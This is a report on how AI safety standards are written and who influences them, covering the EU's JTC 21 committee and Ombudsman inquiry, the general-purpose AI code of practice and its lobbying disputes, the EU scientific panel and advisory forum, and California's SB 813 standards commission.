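The inclusiveness task group can bring more people into the committee's work, but it does not write requirements for AI systems. SBS and ETUC proposed the group. Since January 2023 it has met monthly, surveyed the members, suggested ways to widen participation and helped produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

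Public money removes some of the barriers that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2023, such as fees and the cost of staff time. According to the Commission's own evaluation of the regulation, published in June 2025, the grants offset most of what the four organisations spend on standards work. The evaluation also found that they still struggled with the length of the process, the way standards organisations govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills. The organisations thought that their allies' patchy participation at national level also weakened them at European level. This makes sense because national committees decide the votes, so ANEC can convince every expert in a working group and still lose in countries where no consumer group sits on the committee.

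Other advocacy groups take part without this special status, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. The European Commission mentions separate project grants to help civil society and small firms participate.

### Two counts of the members

Nobody outside the committee can look up who its members work for. The online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents requires a login, and an expert's entry there shows only the national body that appointed them. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes should not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without consent. Two attempts to count the members have given opposite impressions.

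The first count came from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The report drew on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Social media is a useful source because people advertise this work. The report opens with an Oracle executive's LinkedIn post saying the company was proud to be at the forefront of AI standardisation. The second count was a questionnaire by the inclusiveness task group. The Commission cited it to the Ombudsman as evidence against the claim that industry dominates.

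| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Outside research into individual members | Questionnaire to members |
| People covered | 143 | Not given in the Commission's reply |
| Response rate | Does not apply | Not given in the Commission's reply |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% academic, 9% civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half |

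The two results are closer than they look. In the first count, 55% of the 143 people, or about 79, worked for a company or a consultancy, and about 64 did not. A majority is 72, so if all 64 fit one of the questionnaire's four categories, moving eight people from "consultancy" to "independent" would turn the industry majority into a minority.

Much therefore depends on who counts as independent. A retired engineer who pays her own train fare is clearly independent. A self-employed consultant may have several clients, including a cloud company that pays for his days in the working group. He could truthfully tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would have grouped him with the companies. Both labels can mislead, since another consultant might work only for hospitals or a ministry. The American rule, which classifies committee members by who sponsors their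 seats, would settle most such cases, but only if members disclose their sponsors.

Other categories also have unclear boundaries. A professor may run a laboratory funded by a developer. Equinet could be classed under civil society or public authorities. SBS is formally one of the representatives of society but speaks for businesses, and the Commission's summary does not show how the questionnaire classified SBS's experts.

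Each method also has a likely bias. People who mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn are often looking for clients, so research that relies on social media may find too many consultants and too few civil servants. The result of a questionnaire depends on who replies. Suppose a committee has 200 experts, 110 of them from industry. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others reply, there will be 44 industry answers and 54 others, and industry's share will appear to be 45% when it is really 55%. A difference of that size is plausible when a group concerned with inclusiveness asks the questions, because people who care about the subject are more likely to answer.

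The campaign group's count deserves somewhat more trust than the questionnaire because it gives a sample size and a definite rule for counting consultants, even though the group set out to show corporate dominance. A trade unionist chaired the task group that ran the questionnaire, so its origin was less partisan than the Commission's use of it might suggest. But its results are on the closed platform, where outsiders cannot check them. A fair reading of both is that about half the experts come from industry, though the exact share depends on how one counts a few dozen people whose clients are unknown.

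Neither count has a category for technical evaluators. Someone who tests AI systems for a living could be counted as a consultant, an academic or an independent, and Algorithm Audit's experts would presumably be counted as civil society. A count of members who have run such tests would be more useful, because the committee must write tests that are reproducible.

A group's share of the members is also a poor measure of its influence. Working groups proceed by consensus, so one well-prepared expert who attends every meeting has more influence than three who only read the minutes. *Bias baked in* describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded. The funding may matter more than the numbers, because experts need it to keep attending into the third year.

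### Why the Commission wants industry in the room

The European Commission said industry has a central role because translating legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and because companies are the main users of the standards.

The first reason is a good one for much of the work. Engineers who have built a credit-scoring system know which records it can keep and where its accuracy drops. An outside evaluator may know more about testing, but is unlikely to know how the product behaves after two years of use in a bank. The first reason is weaker for policy questions, because knowing how to reduce the error rate for older applicants from 6% to 4% doesn't qualify an engineer to decide whether 4% is low enough.

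The second reason assumes that the users of a standard are the companies that follow it. They do need clear text that they can apply at a reasonable cost. But the standard also affects rejected applicants and monitored workers, who have much less opportunity to complain when a requirement is too weak. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standardisation is "market-driven, profit-led". Her description fits a system that began as a way for manufacturers to make compatible parts, but the EU now uses that system to protect people from discrimination.

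Companies will also apply most of these standards to themselves, because the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment in-house. If a clause calls for "appropriate" testing, an employee of the company selling the product will be the first to interpret it, and no outside evaluator has to agree before the sale. Precise wording therefore matters more than it would under independent inspection, and a company on the drafting committee has more to gain from a vague clause.

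Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which publish their members' names and aim for a balance of interests. The Commission refused. It said that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this rule would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. It added that someone would first have to assess how publishing the membership or the documents would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards.

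AI companies should not be banned from the committee, and the 2016 expert-group rules do not ban them. Those rules require the declaration only from individuals who sit in a personal capacity, and they let companies, trade unions and charities sit openly as organisations. JTC 21's experts formally act in a personal capacity even when an employer pays for their time, so the rule seems not to fit them. The committee could keep all its industry experts and record who pays them. The Commission's objection is a reason to choose disclosure over exclusion, and the campaigners had mostly asked for disclosure.

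### Six late drafts

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards, but they missed the deadline. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes to the usual procedure.

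The boards asked JTC 21 to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish each text and send it to the responsible working group "for information and final comments", and the draft would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the national bodies approved the draft at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. Any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

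CEN-CENELEC stressed that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the Annex III organisations, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. Still, the measures shifted influence towards the small group's members. Choosing "already active" experts makes sense if the aim is speed, because they know the drafts. But the people most active in a slow committee tend to be those whose employers give them the time, so the criterion preserves any imbalance the committee already had.

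The treatment of comments probably hurt the four funded organisations more than the national bodies. A national body that dislikes a draft can vote against it at the enquiry. ANEC and ETUC cannot vote, so at that stage they can only comment or try to persuade a national body to act. Under the October measures, if a draft won approval, no comment could change the first edition. JTC 21 promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, but by then companies will have designed their compliance around the first one and will have a reason to resist changes.

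There was a case for finishing the standards quickly, and not only for the sake of business, because late standards gave legislators a reason to postpone the law itself. The EU did so through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. Duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028, a year late. People whom the Act protects from biased hiring software also have to wait, so an advocacy group that insists on more discussion may be harming its own cause.

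The new dates are fixed. The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin once the standards or other support were ready, and on these dates at the latest. That would have let a committee with many industry members influence when the law began to apply to industry. With fixed dates, a company that delays a standard mainly makes its own compliance harder.

On 14 October 2026 the Commission published the reference of EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) identifies it as the first harmonised standard under the Act. Providers of high-risk systems may use it to set up their internal procedures, including those for monitoring products already on sale. Authorities will presume that providers who do so meet Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon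 Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not cover accuracy, data or human oversight.

EN 18286 was easier to finish than some other standards because it describes procedures, and its drafters did not have to agree on how to measure bias or what error rate is tolerable. It still took nearly a year to get from the start of its public enquiry, which CEN and CENELEC announced in autumn 2025, to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft that enters its enquiry in December 2026 would be cited shortly before the first duties begin in December 2027, leaving companies a few weeks to redesign their products around it. The European Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. Its officials would then make some of the choices that the law had left to the committee.

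### The Ombudsman's inquiry

While JTC 21 was falling behind, Corporate Europe Observatory was trying to find out who was on the committee. In December 2024 it asked the Commission whether a process with no public minutes or list of participants allowed for democratic control. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation and pointed to a code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting and which limits what they may reveal about one another.

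In May 2025 the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission mentioned that five officials in the responsible unit can log in to JTC 21's folders. It evidently distinguishes between being able to read a document on someone else's platform and holding it.

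By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It asked for public disclosure of the experts' affiliations, a requirement that consultants name their clients, open access to minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman's conclusions are not binding, and she can examine the conduct of EU institutions but has no power over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The complaint therefore had to focus on the Commission's obligations to the public when it relies on a private committee.

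Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice supported the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), stone beneath a Dublin building had swelled and cracked it, and the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, partly because the Commission controls the process. It cited the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the standards organisations' commercial interests, so the Commission had to disclose the standards.

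Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and asked the European Commission how it monitored JTC 21. The Commission accepted that it had a duty to monitor the committee in detail. It described its observers, its 2025 review and the reports that CEN and CENELEC send it every six months, which must cover how the two bodies have involved small firms and civil society. On access to documents, the Commission argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or lists of members, because a standard has no legal effect and is not part of the law until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that disclosing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

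This is a reasonable reading of the ruling, which concerned finished standards. But the public gains a right to the text only when the standard is cited, which is too late to change the first edition. The public enquiry partly addresses this by giving outsiders a draft to comment on, but it does not show which experts proposed a particular limit or what alternatives the working group rejected.

The European Ombudsman was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for explaining how it monitored the committee and tried to make it inclusive. But she noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission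 had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account, meaningfully reviewing the substance of standards before approving them, and working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the organisations to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

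The finding clears the Commission of bad administration but does not settle whether industry has too much influence in JTC 21. Settling that would require the information about members that the campaigners were asking for. The Commission could still ask for this information through the requests it writes to CEN and CENELEC. The current request already obliges them to report on who takes part, and a future one could require that report to include a public breakdown of each working group by employer and, for consultants, by client. CEN and CENELEC are free to refuse a request, but they would have to weigh refusal against the value of a citation in the Official Journal, which is a large part of why companies buy their standards.

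## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Under the AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms tied to what such models can do. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, long before a committee like JTC 21 could have finished any standards, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime.

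Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act gives developers the leading role in writing such a code and everyone else a supporting one. The Commission's AI Office instead asked a small group of independent experts to write the text, while developers and everyone else commented.

### Thirteen people with the pen

After an open call, the AI Office appointed 13 people to lead four working groups, five as chairs or co-chairs and eight as vice-chairs. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led another. One group covered transparency and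 copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and together wrote the chapter on safety and security.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, counts nearly 400 approved organisations, so many of them presumably sent several people. The drafters received far fewer written submissions: 427 to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

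The drafters had little time to read the comments. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out three weeks later. A drafter reading all 354 submissions would have had to get through about 17 a day, including weekends, while rewriting the text. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the comments were making the code more specific and coherent but called the schedule "insane". A third draft followed in March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

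### How discrimination left the list

The code's list of systemic risks determines what a developer must look for in every advanced model. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

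The second draft added a category of risks that developers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to be moved into it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers they sent to national governments, reported that the two companies used identical words. The third draft moved discrimination into that category, so developers had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

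The digital rights group CDT also objected, arguing in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that a recital gives discrimination as an example. Members of the European Parliament told the Commission that the drafts were narrowing a text legislators had agreed on, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

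According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters argued that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the company that builds a product on it should answer for violations of people's rights. The Act's definition also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but a small, old model can reject women's job applications as unfairly as a new one.

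This dispute combines scientific, policy and legal questions. Evaluators can study whether tests on a bare model predict how a recruitment product built on it will treat applicants. Whether the model's developer or the product's maker should prevent the harm is a policy choice, and the courts have the final say on what the Act's definition means. The drafters' published reason mostly concerns the policy choice. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but the drafters could also have found the argument persuasive.

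Industry did not get everything it asked for. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory list too, arguing that it depends heavily on the product built around a model. Nearly the same argument had worked for discrimination, but the drafters kept manipulation on the list. They may have thought that a model's power to persuade grows with its general abilities in a way that bias does not. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists the four risks that developers must always manage under the final code: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

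Developers must also list other potentially systemic risks that their model might pose. The list might include discrimination, but developers make the first judgement about whether to include it.

### Outside testing stays in

The first draft said that developers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or suitable third parties. Below this, it listed open questions, such as when outside testing might be counterproductive and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such an immature industry.

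Civil society groups disagreed about the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves than under the second draft. The human rights group WITNESS recalls in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it complained of a retreat from outside evaluation as the default, though it may have been comparing the text with the first draft.

The paper in the German register argued that outside assessment should be optional. It noted that a recital of the Act allows internal or external testing, and that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks. It proposed encouraging outside assessment before release only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked enough in-house expertise, and it could find a qualified assessor. Large developers would hardly ever admit to lacking expertise, so the expertise condition alone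 would have exempted most of them.

The final chapter requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer may skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These exceptions resemble the first and third conditions in the lobby paper, but the chapter does not exempt developers for having in-house experts.

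The code did not settle who is qualified to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that at a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence. Strict criteria should improve the tests that take place, but they also shrink the pool of evaluators and make it easier for a developer to say it could not find a qualified one.

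Several drafters work on severe AI risks or how to govern them, so they may have found it easier to hold firm on outside testing than on discrimination. Two provisions are too few to establish a pattern, but experts will probably be best at defending provisions on subjects they know well, so whoever appoints them has a lot of influence over the result.

### The complaint about access

Developers could join the plenary like everyone else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The roughly 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the promised minutes.

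In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not write comments or unmute themselves. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* says that participants could give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate, because the campaigners also mention speaking slots, though people sometimes had to apply for these before seeing the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

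Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels conflicts with the Commission's description of the process, which says that developers had workshops in addition to the plenary because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a reasonable defence of the workshops, but it does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

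Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but participants had no vote and 13 people wrote the text, so getting an argument to those 13 people mattered much more than how many participants a group had.

For the same reason, the campaigners objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the process. Insiders told them that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. Drafters had hundreds of submissions and three weeks to redraft, so a summary could easily determine which arguments they noticed. One of the firms, Wavestone, also helps French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools. A professor of public management consulted by the campaigners said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The campaigners prepared a complaint to the European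 Ombudsman, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

A more serious allegation concerned the last months of drafting, after the final public draft had been released. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit, wrote that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that this put the whole process at risk. If they are right, these companies could respond to wording that others had not seen.

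### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Gardhouse and colleagues put the number of signatories at 24 in 2026.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply with the Act. Signatories can show that they meet their duties by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other developers have the same duties but must show compliance another way. Signing the code gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, because the code does not treat adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, which has begun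 to enforce the rules, also chairs a taskforce where signatories can regularly discuss what the code requires and how to apply it consistently.

Since signing is voluntary, developers could threaten to stay out. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Someone from a civil society group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign. Advocacy groups had no comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. The drafters had no financial interest in a weak code, but they presumably wanted developers to use it. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could adopt the code even without the companies' signatures, which would have weakened the threat.

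Even so, independent drafters had some clear advantages over a committee like JTC 21. They finished in just over nine months, whereas JTC 21 took more than five years to get its first standard cited in the Official Journal. Their identities were public. They could also reject a request from industry without overcoming sustained opposition from a committee with half its members from industry.

This faster process gave commenters weaker rights than they have at ISO and ANSI, where somebody has to respond to every comment and there is a route for appeals. The Commission's description of the code's drafting mentions no such duty to respond and no appeals. The drafters could have published the main requests they received, with a sentence or two on why they accepted or rejected each one. That would have taken a few days and would have shown whether they removed discrimination from the list because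 of the law, the science or the threat not to sign.

The drafters also had no control over how the Commission would use their text, and once they had finished it they could only make recommendations. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), they said they had written for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Only the Commission could change the threshold. The drafters asked for regular updates, perhaps every two years, and for a reporting channel to protect whistleblowers.

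### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

Two permanent bodies now advise the Commission on the Act. The Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, almost eleven months after the code came out. The table draws on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* and *AI Advisory Forum*, and on its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
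|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 experts | 174 members, plus two EU agencies and three standards organisations with permanent seats |
| Selection | The Commission chooses individuals for their expertise, with at most three from any country | The Commission chose from more than 700 applications across industry, academia and civil society |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations of interest | Industry has seats |
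| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Main power | Can alert the AI Office to a risk on its own initiative | Gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks |

An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 when every seat is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding information from the developer or evaluating the model itself. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but the AI Office first weighs the request against the need to protect the developer's trade secrets. This is close to the division between authority over the science and authority over the policy response, since the panel judges the danger and officials choose what to do. But officials also control some of the evidence the panel needs. The AI Office must give the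 panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents (Article 16 of the regulation), but it doesn't have to when it closes an alert without acting (Article 19).

Four of the code's 13 drafters sit on the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what the text was meant to achieve, though they may be slow to notice its gaps. Other members, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, run organisations that test AI models. The independence rule covers an expert's own job and contracts but is less clear about someone whose employer tests models for a developer, so the public declarations of interest are important.

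On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Automated AI research was one of the six risks in the code's first draft but is not listed separately among the final four. Unlike a drafting group that has finished its work, a standing panel can return to such a subject when the evidence changes.

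The advisory forum is the only formal body where the AI Act guarantees civil society a role in advising on how the Act is implemented, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms and has a staff member on the forum, counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. Trade associations are often registered as non-profits too, so the share that represents the public could be smaller. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and the forum missed the debate on the amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. In early July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

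Suppose a member of the forum finds good evidence that a widely used model discriminates against disabled people. The forum cannot issue an alert and must normally wait for a request before it gives an opinion. The member could try to persuade three panellists to ask for a hearing, but an alert would still need 31 votes on a panel where affected groups have no reserved seats.

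## California's proposed standards commission and the law that replaced it

The EU put its independent experts on one advisory body and its interest groups on another. In June 2026, California's Legislature was considering Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which would have created a single commission on which an academic, a workers' representative and two business people would each have one vote on AI safety standards. By the end of August, legislators had removed the commission and the state's power to write the standards from the bill. But in November, a state report recommended that California write standards.

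### How the bill changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney turned it into an AI bill a month later. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists eight sets of amendments in all. The table shows the main changes, based on the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who sets the standards | What passing does for a developer in court |
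|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private organisations that the attorney general designates | Gives it a defence against claims for injury or damage |
| May 2025 | The same, within minimum requirements from the attorney general | The court presumes it took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | Private auditors, under plans they submit to a new state commission | No special effect |
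| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | No special effect at first; from July, a court may count the audit as evidence |
| September 2026 (the law) | Nobody writes new ones; a state agency and its working groups "identify" standards | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

Under the 2025 versions, the same private organisations would have held most of the authority both to measure the danger and to decide how much of it was acceptable. Each would have written its own plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk", certified the models that met its requirements and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer did. A developer could have chosen the organisation with the easiest plan, and a certificate would have been very valuable to a developer facing a lawsuit. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back in May 2025.

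McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 with a state commission in charge. The private organisations became independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside AI auditors that the state has designated as qualified. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

Under the June amendments, the commission itself would write the standards. "Minimum compliance" standards would check whether an AI system meets state law, and "advanced safety" standards would check whether it goes well beyond the law. The advanced standards had to include criteria for judging whether a system's risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, the people it affects and how severe and likely the harms are. That judgment requires both science and policy, so the commission would have held both kinds of authority.

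### Counting the votes

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists the commission's seats and the changes McNerney agreed to make.

| Seat | Who chooses, June version | Who chooses, after the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor | Governor |
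| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | Nobody: the president of the state accountancy board, or a delegate | Governor, from practising accountants |
| Attorney general, or a delegate | Nobody: the seat comes with the office | The same |

Neither version reserved a seat for someone who tests AI models. There was a case for leaving evaluators out, since the commission would decide which of them could work as IVOs and when to suspend them. But leaving them out meant the academic was the only member who had to know about AI safety, and not all AI safety researchers test models.

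The bill's text contained no voting rule. If a simple majority of the seven members was enough, 15 of the 35 possible four-member majorities would leave out the academic.

An example of a technical decision is how many times an auditor must attempt a hacking task before reporting that a model can't do it. If the model succeeds one time in ten, an auditor who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing only failures. With 50 attempts, that chance drops to about 0.5%. Suppose the academic wants 50 attempts, both business members want five because it is cheaper, and the other four members can't follow the argument. The academic needs three of those four votes to win, and the business members need two. If each of the four voted by coin toss, the academic would win about 31% of the time.

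In practice they would probably side with whoever they trusted. If the civil society and workers' representatives backed the academic, one more vote would be enough. The result would depend more on alliances than on the arithmetic, yet the arithmetic doesn't need a vote. The commission would only need to decide what chance of missing a dangerous ability was acceptable, and an evaluator could then calculate the number of attempts needed.

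Suppose the commission has to make a policy decision, such as whether a medical chatbot can give dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and still count as safe, or only once in 100,000. If the businesses favour the looser limit and the representatives of civil society and workers favour the stricter one, each side needs two of the remaining three members, who are the academic, the head of the accountancy board and the attorney general. The academic and the head of the accountancy board could together outvote the attorney general, the only one of the three whom Californians elect.

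So people without technical knowledge could easily have decided how to test, and two specialists could have decided how much risk was acceptable, depending on who sided with whom. The business seats were open to companies that only use AI, and a hospital chain might want very strict tests of the systems it buys.

The change to the appointments came from Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill on condition that legislators could choose "a meaningful share" of the members, so that no one branch of government would have undue influence. McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. But another amendment gave the governor the accountancy seat, so the governor's share fell only from five seats to four, still a majority. Those four seats were for the two businesses, the academic and the accountant. A governor who wanted lenient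 standards could have appointed four people who agreed, and they would not have needed any votes from the members representing civil society, workers or the attorney general.

Of the seats in the bill, the amended accountancy seat came closest to being one for an evaluator. Its holder needed experience in "assurance services" for AI, which means checking a company's claims or controls and vouching for them. An accountant can tell whether a developer followed its own testing procedure and kept proper records, but may not know whether the procedure would reveal a dangerous ability.

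The seven-member commission also depended on another bill, AB 1709. If that bill passed and created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, the new body would take over the work and the seven-member commission would not be formed.

### Could seven people know enough?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. The Chamber told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that companies use AI in healthcare, finance, transport, scientific research and many other fields, each with its own risks. It argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge testing methods in all of them, whereas established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

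The bill let the commission's seven members draw on outside expertise, which they would have needed because someone who can test a system that reads X-rays probably can't test one that balances a power grid. Independent experts could submit draft standards, and the commission had to set up working groups for outside advice. The committee's analyst suggested that such groups could also develop the individual standards and recommend them to the full commission. Another option was to give the commission more staff from the agency that housed it.

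If specialists had done the drafting, the seven would have needed only enough understanding to question a draft and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which is a much more realistic requirement. The EU's experience is also evidence against the Chamber's preferred route. The 13 drafters of the code of practice finished much sooner than the far larger JTC 21, though their code covered only general-purpose models.

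The Chamber's objection about procedure was stronger. California's Administrative Procedure Act requires state agencies to give public notice and take comments when they make a regulation, and it allows people to challenge the result in court. The bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow these rules. If it did not have to, a union that thought a standard too weak or a company that thought it unworkable might have had no right to an answer and no way to appeal. The committee's analyst suggested that the commission adopt standards through the Act's process.

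TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to California acting alone. Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut had a pilot programme, so a developer could face conflicting sets of "best practices". This is a real problem, but it's a reason to copy good standards from elsewhere, which the amended bill required the commission to do where practicable.

Supporters argued that standards are easier to update than statutes. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that nobody had reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI or what the tests should measure. It praised the plan for the commission to set standards and independent auditors to apply them. Omidyar Network, which funds technology policy work, said the state would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as safety and privacy, and experts would verify whether AI systems achieved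 them.

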